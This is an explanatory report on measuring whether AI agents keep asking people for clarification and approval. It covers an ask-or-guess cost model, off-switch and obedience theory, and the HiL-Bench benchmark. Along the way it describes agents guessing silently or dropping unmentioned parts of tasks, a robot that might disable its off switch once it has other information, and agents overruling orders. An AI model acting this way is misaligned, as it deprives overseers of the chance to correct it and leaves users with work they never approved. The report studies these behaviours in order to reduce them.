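# Measuring whether capable AI agents keep seeking human input when it matters

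## Why capable agents might stop asking people

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a database connection, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Eventually it reaches a situation its instructions do not cover, and it must either decide for itself or stop and ask someone. Researchers and developers have begun to measure whether agents decide or ask. An agent that rarely asks may have become good at finding things out, or it may have become used to guessing, and the two look similar from the outside.

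A finance manager might tell an agent to build the company's third-quarter sales report from its order database without saying whether quarters are fiscal or calendar. If the company's financial year begins on 1 February, its fiscal third quarter runs from August to October, while the calendar third quarter runs from July to September. The two versions share two of their three months, so either would look plausible, and the manager could easily forward the wrong one.

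The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, runs the tool calls it requests and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A change to either can alter how often a question reaches a person.

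The agent works in a loop. The model requests a list of the database's tables, the harness runs the request, and the model reads the result and decides what to request next. After a few rounds, the agent has found a column of order dates and opened a folder of older reports. It now needs start and end dates for a query, but the manager's request doesn't say whether quarters are calendar or fiscal. If an older report is headed "three months ended 31 October", the agent can work out the convention without asking. If nothing in the files helps, it has several options, which *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of agents on everyday tasks, sets out as categories. It can ask and wait, ask while it continues working, assume calendar quarters and flag the assumption, treat calendar quarters as established, or drop the part that depends on the answer without mentioning it. If it asks and waits, the manager's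 reply ("fiscal") comes back through the harness like any other result, and the agent fills in the dates and continues.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies database queries of this sort. When the agent does not ask about an ambiguity, the paper calls a right answer an "ungrounded success" and a wrong one a "silent failure". It counts an ambiguity as addressed only when the agent asks about it. This suits a test in which only the user has the answer, but it would misjudge an agent that had found the old report.

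### Clarification, approval and deference

The question about quarters is a clarification question, which an agent asks when it lacks a fact or is unsure what the manager wants. An agent makes an approval request when it can act but needs permission. For example, it can email the finished report to the board, but asks the manager before sending it. Deference comes after either kind of exchange, and means that the person's answer, instruction or judgement decides what the agent does next.

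Claude Code sends approval requests and clarifying questions through the same channel. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the harness pauses when the model tries to use a tool that no earlier rule has approved, and also when the model calls AskUserQuestion, which presents one to four multiple-choice questions. Whether an approval request appears depends largely on rules in the harness, whereas a clarifying question starts with the model, so either can disappear while the other stays. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, calls to AskUserQuestion still reach the user. Conversely, if a developer gives the agent a restricted list of tools and forgets to include AskUserQuestion, the agent can request permission but cannot use that tool to ask the user anything.

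In practice, too, an agent can often ask for confirmation and still rarely ask for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different habits. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, when the user wanted to review first, and in 16% when the user had told them to act. So agents followed users' instructions about confirmation fairly closely. Clarification was much rarer. On tasks that required finding information, where users left out the most, only two models (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) asked a clarification question in more than 5% of runs.

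Counting an agent's questions doesn't measure whether it follows the answers. An agent may ask whether to use calendar or fiscal quarters, be told "fiscal", and still write July to September, which is a calendar quarter.

### Reasons to expect less asking

The least worrying reason is that better agents need less help. An agent that checks the old reports has no reason to ask the manager. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from software problems and gave a simulated user the full description and the locations of the files that needed changing. An agent could ask the user for those locations or, in principle, find them by searching the code. Llama 3.1 70B and Deepseek-v2 asked for them in about 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked in 12%. Sonnet 4 also seemed to need them less, since it solved 61% of tasks without them and 67% with them.

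The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a partial exception to the pattern. It asked for locations least often, in 9% of tasks, yet it solved 60% of tasks when it had them and 38% when it did not. The researchers did not randomly assign which tasks came with locations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model that asks few questions may still need the answers. An agent also can't find everything by searching. For example, no file will show that the manager wants calendar quarters just this once because the board is comparing the company with a competitor.

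A less comfortable reason is that training and testing can reward agents for not asking. Most tests of agents use fully specified tasks. Anthropic advises test writers to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description. Otherwise an agent can fail through no fault of its own, as when a task asks for a script without naming the file path its tests expect. SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, excludes underspecified issues. Such tests measure skill cleanly, but an agent gains nothing in them by asking. When a task does have a gap, *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) observes that a lucky guess scores the same as a question. The guess may well score better. If the test provides nobody to reply, an agent that stops to ask which kind of quarter is meant gets zero, while one that always picks calendar quarters gets full marks whenever that is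 right. Training a model on that reward gives it a strong incentive to guess.

Some evidence suggests that training does have this effect, though it comes from older models and concerns abstention (declining to give a definite answer) rather than asking. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with their counterparts that lacked such training, and found that abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. It also tested published intermediate versions of another model, Tülu 3, and found that the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made abstention worse.

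The cause seems to be what the training contains rather than reinforcement learning itself. *Abstain-R1* (2026) mixed unanswerable questions into the training and rewarded useful clarifications. Abstention, clarification quality and accuracy on answerable questions all improved. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends that tests include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

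People also give agents more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, the default for interactive terminal sessions. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so a setting that seems to be about approvals affects clarification too.

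OpenAI gives developers similar advice. *Using GPT-6.2* says that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and it offers prompts to counter this. The prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, and to stop for a change of scope, a real obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive action. Such advice isn't necessarily careless, since an agent can lose three hours waiting for an answer. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built AskUserQuestion, changed the tool after hearing that it was blocking long jobs. OpenAI's guide also describes a gentler remedy, a tool that lets the agent post its question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. With this tool, the agent in the example could lay out the report's charts while the manager is at lunch.

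Some developers encourage their models to ask. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In its October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask as appropriate. Its example is an assistant that deletes every file when told to "clean up my desktop". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists asking instead of guessing among the behaviours to test. *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training objective on measurements of which missing facts affect success and which questions a user can answer. It is therefore reasonable to expect agents to ask less, but not certain that they will.

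### What a falling ask rate leaves open

The simplest thing to measure is the ask rate, the share of tasks, sessions or turns in which the agent asks a person anything. Setting needless questions aside, it is a product of three quantities:

ask rate = g × n × d

The ask rate is g × n × d, where g is the share of tasks with a gap that only a person can fill, n is the chance that the agent notices such a gap, and d is the chance that it asks once it has noticed. Suppose 40% of reporting tasks have such a gap, the agent notices three quarters of them, and it asks about 80% of those it notices. The ask rate is then 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 24%.

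The rate could fall to 12% for several reasons. The company may have put its reporting calendar in the shared folder, removing half of the gaps, which is purely an improvement. But the agent may instead notice half as many gaps as before, or notice them all and ask half as often. In both of these cases it guesses where it used to ask, yet the log of questions shows the same 12%. Checking the finished reports would reveal only some of this guessing, because most of the guesses will be right if most managers do mean calendar quarters. A steady rate isn't reassuring either. If users start handing over larger and vaguer tasks, g rises, and an agent that asks no more often than before is failing to ask about more gaps.

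Needless questions also make it harder to interpret a drop in how often agents ask. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. An agent could drop most of its questions without losing anything it needed, apart from whatever value there is in confirming what the user said.

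### Where a decline can begin

To benefit from human input, an agent has to notice a gap in its information, decide to ask, ask in time and use the answer. It can fail at any of these steps.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that ambiguity is usually easier to notice than a missing fact, because the competing readings are present in the request, while a missing fact may leave no sign. The word "quarter" has two familiar meanings, and an agent that knows how companies keep accounts has a fair chance of noticing this and stopping. But nothing in the manager's request indicates that returned orders should not count as sales. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that the most common failure in single-turn settings was to overlook the ambiguity and build on a likely reading, such as assuming that "clean up" a data set always means deleting the rows with missing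 values.

An agent may notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate reasoning of models given questions with a missing premise. After reinforcement learning on such questions, one Qwen3 model recognised the problem in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it recognised that information was missing and answered anyway. These models had no person to consult, so the result bears on asking only indirectly, but Trinh and colleagues saw a similar gap in agents that did. More practice at spotting missing information will not help an agent that already spots it. Gu and colleagues largely closed the gap between recognising the problem and declining to answer by training models to commit to a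 judgement on whether a question was answerable before they began to solve it. Even agents that do ask may ask unhelpful questions. *ClarEval* records some, such as "Can you provide more details?", that do not tell the user which details are missing.

An answer becomes less useful as the agent's work proceeds. Suppose an agent preparing a board report needs to know whether to use fiscal or calendar years. The answer is most useful before the agent writes its query. An hour later, the agent has to rebuild the report, and once the board has read the figures, they have to be corrected. The ask rate doesn't reflect this delay, because it counts a question the same way whether the agent asks it in the second minute or the fiftieth.

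That figure also doesn't show whether the agent used the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder got file locations from the simulated user and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of tasks when it had received the locations and 55% when it had not. In *PersonaCUABench*, when an agent asked about an omitted requirement, the finished work met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but only 10 of 33 on information tasks. The agent is not always to blame. In one information task, it asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. All four runs failed. No good answer to the first question was available, so the agent needed to tell the user what it had found on the site and ask again.

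## How much asking is warranted as competence grows

A falling ask rate is a problem only if the agent has stopped asking questions that are worth asking. Judging a decline therefore requires a standard for which questions are worth asking. The simplest standard compares the expected loss from guessing with the expected loss from asking.

### The ask-or-guess inequality

Suppose the agent building the quarterly report would guess the right kind of quarter with probability p, and the manager would answer correctly with probability h. A wrong choice costs L, counted here in minutes of someone's time, and a question costs c. Guessing has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking and following the answer has an expected loss of c + (1 − h)L, because the manager can be wrong too. Asking is the better choice when

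(h − p)L > c

which is the same as p being below h − c/L.

If the manager always knows the answer (h = 1), a question takes five minutes and a wrong report takes 100 minutes to redo, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.95. If the wrong figures would reach the board and take 10,000 minutes to correct (about four working weeks), it should ask whenever p is below 0.9995. An agent that is 99% sure should therefore guess in the first case, where asking avoids only one minute of rework on average, and ask in the second, where it avoids 100.

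Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* worked out the general idea that the value of learning a fact is how much it improves the expected result of a decision. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, and learning both would add 29/96. The gain from learning both is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, so the value of a fact depends partly on what else the company knows.

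Some facts affect how well a plan turns out but are not worth asking about, because knowing them would not change the plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which a person holds facts missing from the agent's records, and uses a solver to compute how much each fact matters to the plan. In one task, about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, while the true price of maltose changes the blend. The models tested were not good at telling these two kinds of fact apart. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

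*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model do the calculation itself. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, drafts some questions, simulates the possible answers and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. After subtracting a penalty for asking, it asks the question with the largest net gain, or acts if no question has a positive one. The paper tests this on a guessing game that mixes animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a low penalty per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. A fixed threshold does worse because it requires the same confidence for an animal as for a diagnosis.

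### Which questions competence removes

Greater competence raises p when the agent could find or work out the answer itself, for example by checking old reports to see which quarters the company uses.

Now suppose the manager wants sales broken down by region, product, customer or salesperson, and nothing in the request or the files favours any of the four. Every agent, however capable, has a one in four chance of guessing right. If a wrong breakdown takes 100 minutes to fix (L = 100), guessing loses 75 minutes on average, while asking takes five. Asking is worthwhile unless a wrong breakdown takes less than about seven minutes to fix. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that no amount of model capability can supply the budget and preferred departure time missing from a request to book a flight to London.

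Knowing the person does help. In one of their tests, the agent sees five of a traveller's earlier flight choices before it predicts the next. A record of what this manager chose last quarter could likewise raise p well above 0.25, if the agent can see it and the manager still wants the same thing. That improvement comes from information about the manager, which a more capable model would still lack without the record.

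This gives a rough standard for how much asking should decline. An agent might meet 100 gaps a month, 60 of them about accounting facts it could work out and 40 about new preferences like the breakdown. With h = 1, c = 5 and L = 100, it should ask about all 100 if its p on the accounting facts is 0.80. Once that p reaches 0.97, it should ask only about the 40 preferences, and getting better at accounting should not reduce that number further. If it asks only 20 questions, it is guessing about some of the preferences. If L is 10,000, it should still ask about all 100, because 0.97 is below the threshold of 0.9995.

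Once the agent is more accurate than the person, h − p is negative, so asking and following the person's answer does worse on average than acting alone, and the expected loss grows with the stakes. But p varies from question to question. An agent that is right 95% of the time overall might be 99% sure on nine questions in ten and 60% sure on the tenth. On that last question, a manager who is right 90% of the time is much more likely to be right than the agent.

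The less accurate party can also be useful as a check. For example, on questions with two possible answers, an agent might be right 95% of the time and its manager 90%, with independent errors. If a wrong answer loses 10,000 minutes (L = 10,000), the agent loses 500 minutes on average if it guesses and about 1,000 if it asks and obeys. But the two disagree in 14% of cases and are both wrong in only 0.5%. If they discuss each disagreement for another five minutes and this settles it correctly, the average loss falls to about 56 minutes. At L = 100, the same check takes more time than it saves.

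Besides improving accuracy, asking lets people make the decisions they are entitled to make. For example, a manager may be entitled to decide whether the board sees a report, even if the agent could predict the board's reaction better.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

The inequality treats the person's answer as information, but a person may also want to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that tries to serve a person would leave that option open. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise value to the person. Switching off is worth zero, but the robot does not know the action's value.

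*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If it proposes the hotel first, Alice approves with 60% probability, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise the result is zero, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the assistant is more confident that the booking is good, and puts its value between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. The advantage of proposing has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. The example includes no penalty for interrupting Alice, and any penalty above 0.5 would make booking outright the better choice for the more confident assistant.

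Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person approves exactly those actions that are good for her, proposing is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. They then allow for human error. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

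Here π is the probability that the person allows an action of a given value, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her approvals track what is good for her. The second is the robot's expected loss if her corrections were random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

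A robot that is certain of its objective has reason to defer only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot that learns from the person's signals. In that model, if the person is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The incentive to defer may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

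Neth adds the possibility that the assistant mishears Alice. Suppose it mistakes her yes for a no, or the reverse, with probability e, and always does what it thinks it heard. For the uncertain assistant, proposing is then worth 18 − 26e, which beats booking until e reaches about 31%. For the confident assistant, it is worth 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e passes 1.2%. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never leaves a rational decision maker worse off in expectation, but it assumes that she may disregard what she learns, which an agent committed to following the answer cannot do. Neth also points out that the theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and that an agent designed to be especially wary of bad outcomes may prefer not to learn.

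### When less obedience serves the person better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that can follow it or do something else. The person knows her values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The robot learns her values from her orders. The researchers define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot produces compared with following every order.

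The best possible robot uses a person's orders so far to estimate what she values, then picks the action with the highest expected value for her. In expectation, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys, and it always obeys only if the person never errs. In simulations, its obedience starts high and declines as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best for her. If the person errs more often, the robot takes longer to learn her values but eventually gains more by overruling her. A decline in deference can therefore be desirable.

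This depends on the robot having the right picture of what the person might care about. In experiments that removed features from that picture, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than if it had simply obeyed. Suppose the reporting agent models the manager as caring about accuracy and speed, but not confidentiality. When she tells it to leave one region out of the board report, it will take the instruction for a mistake and include the region anyway. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still ends up with the full advantage.

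Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of what a person wants is faulty. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always obey a sensible first order. If the recorded share is well below 100%, the model probably lacks a feature that matters to the person, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and should err on the side of obedience until then.

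### When mistakes are irreparable

Counting losses in minutes makes little sense for a mistake nobody can repair, such as deleting the only copy of the company's orders. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that meets a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances over all T steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own. Ideally both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks would fall towards zero as T grows.

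The paper first shows that this is impossible in general. If the rate of asking tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into narrow bands, and the correct action in one band reveals nothing about the correct action in any other. An agent that asks too seldom has to guess in most bands. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but the risk accumulates. With a million steps, 10,000 bands and 1,000 questions, the agent guesses wrong on roughly 450,000 steps. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, as it does when the proof's sensitivity constant is 1, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of completing every step safely. Greater ability would not help, because nothing the agent has seen bears on the bands it hasn't asked about. The example with four equally likely preferences is the same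 problem on a small scale.

The other half of the paper is more encouraging. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, cite it as proof that agents must go on querying at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, which leaves that half out. Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero, under these assumptions:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy, and the agent knows which family of policies it comes from.
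- That family is simple enough to learn. Formally, it has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and no adversary can choose the exact situations. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the family can produce.
- An action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. (The impossibility proof grants this too.)

The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, since regret measures the agent against the mentor and not against perfect safety.

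A manager who approves every refund up to a fixed limit has a learnable policy of this kind, in which the limit is the only unknown. After asking enough questions about refunds near the limit, the agent can nearly always predict her decision. The guarantee doesn't apply if she judges each customer's case on grounds the agent can't see, or if she changes the limit every month without announcing it.

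The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and shifts weight away from those that the mentor's answers contradict. It asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every case in which the mentor showed the action it is about to take. It also asks at random, with a small probability, even in familiar situations.

The rate of asking may fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions after T steps grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million steps the bound allows questions on 10% of steps with one feature and 72% with ten. A practical agent may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't justify a sudden drop in asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to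 agents that must also do useful work where some actions can't be undone. Under similar assumptions, the rate of asking and the average shortfall per step compared with the mentor both go to zero.

### When the agent's estimates are unreliable

To apply the inequality, an agent has to estimate L, c, h and p. An agent that mistakes a board report for an internal draft may put L at 100 when it is really 10,000, and will then guess in cases where it should ask. If it is unsure of L, it should use the expected value. A 1% chance that L is 10,000 and a 99% chance that it is 100 give an expected L of 199, which raises the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.975.

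Asking takes longer when no one is there to answer. If the manager is out for three hours and the agent can do nothing else meanwhile, c is 180 minutes, and no question about a 100-minute mistake is worth asking. For a 10,000-minute mistake (L = 10,000), the agent should still wait for an answer unless p is above 0.982. Gulati and colleagues found that an answer also loses value as work proceeds.

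Even a well-informed person may not supply the needed fact. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the human role in their planning tasks and gave them the hidden facts in notes. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. If every further reply had the same chance of containing the fact, the agent would need 1.75 replies on average. At five minutes per reply, getting the fact would take almost nine minutes on average.

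The most doubtful number is p, because it is the agent's judgement of itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents before, during and after a task how likely they were to succeed. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Reviewing the finished work did not generally improve the estimates, and those made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than those made after review. Agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs.

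*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task succeeds, given everything so far. This definition suits long tasks, where several next steps may be equally good. But to judge whether a question is worth asking, the agent needs two such forecasts, one with the answer and one without. An agent with low confidence still has little reason to ask if the answer would barely help, for example by raising its chance of success from 60% to 62%.

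These are reasons for the agent to defer more than its own p would justify. Suppose it reports 0.97, but there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the situation and its real probability of guessing right is 0.5. Its overall probability is then about 0.92, and at L = 100 it should ask. A needless question also takes only five minutes, while a wrong guess loses 100 or 10,000, and copies of the same model may repeat the mistake in thousands of sessions. An overconfident agent will also underestimate h, because it will attribute disagreements to the person's errors.

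The people who deploy an agent can measure p instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. They could have it ask about a random 5% of the questions it would otherwise guess on, recording its guess before it sees the answer. Over 1,000 such questions, this takes 250 minutes at five minutes each. If the agent is right 97% of the time, one or two of the 50 answers will contradict its guesses, compared with about ten if it is right 80% of the time. At 80% accuracy, guessing on all 1,000 would use up 20,000 minutes, against 5,000 for asking every time.

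Deferring also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too little confidence in its own judgement will be ineffective, and in their simulations the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. Extra deference therefore makes most sense when the stakes are high, the person knows the answer and nobody has checked the agent's confidence against results.

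## Testing whether agents ask for missing information

A log of an agent's questions doesn't include the ones it should have asked but didn't. To count those, researchers need tasks with known gaps in the information. HiL-Bench (the Human-in-Loop Benchmark), which Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, has 300 such tasks, half about software and half about databases. They contain 1,131 "blockers", the paper's term for gaps that only a person can fill.

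### How Scale built the gaps

The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents have to fix problems in large code repositories, and in BIRD, they have to answer questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. Trinh and colleagues kept tasks that leading models could solve about 85% of the time, given full information and three attempts, so that later failures would be unlikely to come from lack of skill. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task and stored the answers in a registry that the agent can't see.

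About 42% of the blockers are missing facts. In one task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a quick one is. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", because people disagree about which countries belong on the list. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

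Reviewers reject a blocker unless it meets all seven of these criteria:

- Realism: it could plausibly arise in real engineering or data work.
- Criticality: work done without the answer would be wrong or unusable.
- Objectivity: it has a single correct answer.
- Vast search space: the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every possibility in the steps it has. This rules out common defaults, such as three retries, which an experienced developer would guess.
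- Independence: the answer doesn't reveal the answer to another blocker.
- No contamination: the answer appears nowhere in the code, the database or the documents.
- Non-contrivance: the blocker grows out of the task's own context and isn't an arbitrary extra requirement.

Each finished task also has to pass two automatic checks. When reference models have nobody to ask, they must succeed no more than 5% of the time, which shows that they can't get around the missing information. When models receive all of that information at the start, at least one must succeed close to 90% of the time, which shows that the missing information is the main obstacle.

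These rules make failures easy to interpret, but they also exclude many everyday gaps. The choice between fiscal and calendar quarters, for example, would be unlikely to qualify. It has only two readings, so a blind guess is right half the time. Even if a task had four such gaps, an agent that guessed would get them all right on about 6% of attempts. In the ask-or-guess inequality, HiL-Bench covers cases where p, the agent's chance of guessing right, is close to zero, so asking is nearly always warranted. The benchmark can't measure how well an agent handles a gap when it is 80% or 95% sure of the answer.

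### Gaps that appear during the work

Most of the blockers can't be seen from the request alone. An agent asked for a list of overcrowded schools might reasonably expect the database to record overcrowding. It finds out only after opening the tables that no column does, and that nobody has defined "overcrowded".

To measure how much exploration matters, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and let it ask questions, but gave it no access to the database or its documentation. It resolved 11% of the blockers by asking, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the request. An agent therefore can't do well by sending a list of questions before it starts, and a test that showed models only the request would miss most of what HiL-Bench measures.

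The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human(), which simulates a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses a fixed language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the registry's description of every blocker and with sample phrasings of the right question. If the question matches a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". This gives every agent the same answers, whereas a free-form simulated user might give a hint in one run and not in another.

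The tool makes some matching errors. Measured against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. The paper describes rejecting a good question as the worse error, but the tool makes that error more often. If an agent asked one good question about each of four blockers, and the tool had a 91% chance of accepting each, the agent would get all four answers with those questions 69% of the time. Otherwise, it would have to rephrase at least one question, and each rejected question would count against it.

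The tool is also stricter than most colleagues. It rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one. A colleague asked "How do you define the terms in this request?" might fill three gaps at once.

### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two measures and their harmonic mean:

blocker recall = blockers resolved by asking / all blockers

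question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't raise its Ask-F1 much by asking about everything. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

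Ask-F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, though a needless question and a missed blocker rarely do equal harm. Over 100 tasks with four blockers each, one agent might ask 200 questions and resolve 160 blockers, while another asks 800 and resolves 320. The first has 80% precision and 40% recall, and the second has 40% precision and 80% recall, so both have an Ask-F1 of 53%. If each question takes five minutes and each unresolved blocker takes 100 minutes to fix, the total is 25,000 minutes for the first agent and 12,000 for the second. The first agent's total would be lower only if an unresolved blocker took less than about 19 minutes to fix. Anyone using the benchmark to choose an agent should therefore look at precision and recall separately.

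Counting questions alone would be a worse measure. Claude Opus 4.6 asked a similar number of questions on both halves of HiL-Bench, 4.7 per software task and 4.5 per database task, but it resolved 35% of the blockers in the software tasks and 61% in the database tasks.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of ways to train and prompt a small model. One of its tests, IN3, mixes vague instructions with complete ones, and the right choice is to ask about the vague ones and proceed with the complete ones. Versions of the model that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how often they chose correctly across all the instructions.

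Suppose two agents both ask for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, but one also asks on 20% of complete instructions and the other on 60%. If half the instructions are vague and half are complete, the first agent correctly decides whether to ask 83% of the time and the second 63%. HiL-Bench can't detect this difference because its asking condition has no complete tasks.

### Results so far

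The table gives scores from the results table in the latest version of the HiL-Bench paper (May 2026). The pass rates are pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. All the agents ran in SWE-agent, an open research harness.

| Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, must ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
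| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
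| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The paper's body text gives slightly different figures for the best scores when agents could ask for missing information, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. The headline figures combine both kinds of task and are 75–89% with full information and 4–24% when agents could ask.

Every model scored more than 50 percentage points lower when it had to work out for itself what information was missing. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models do worse on software because they know so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with whatever is common elsewhere, whereas an undefined term in an unfamiliar database is easier to recognise as a gap.

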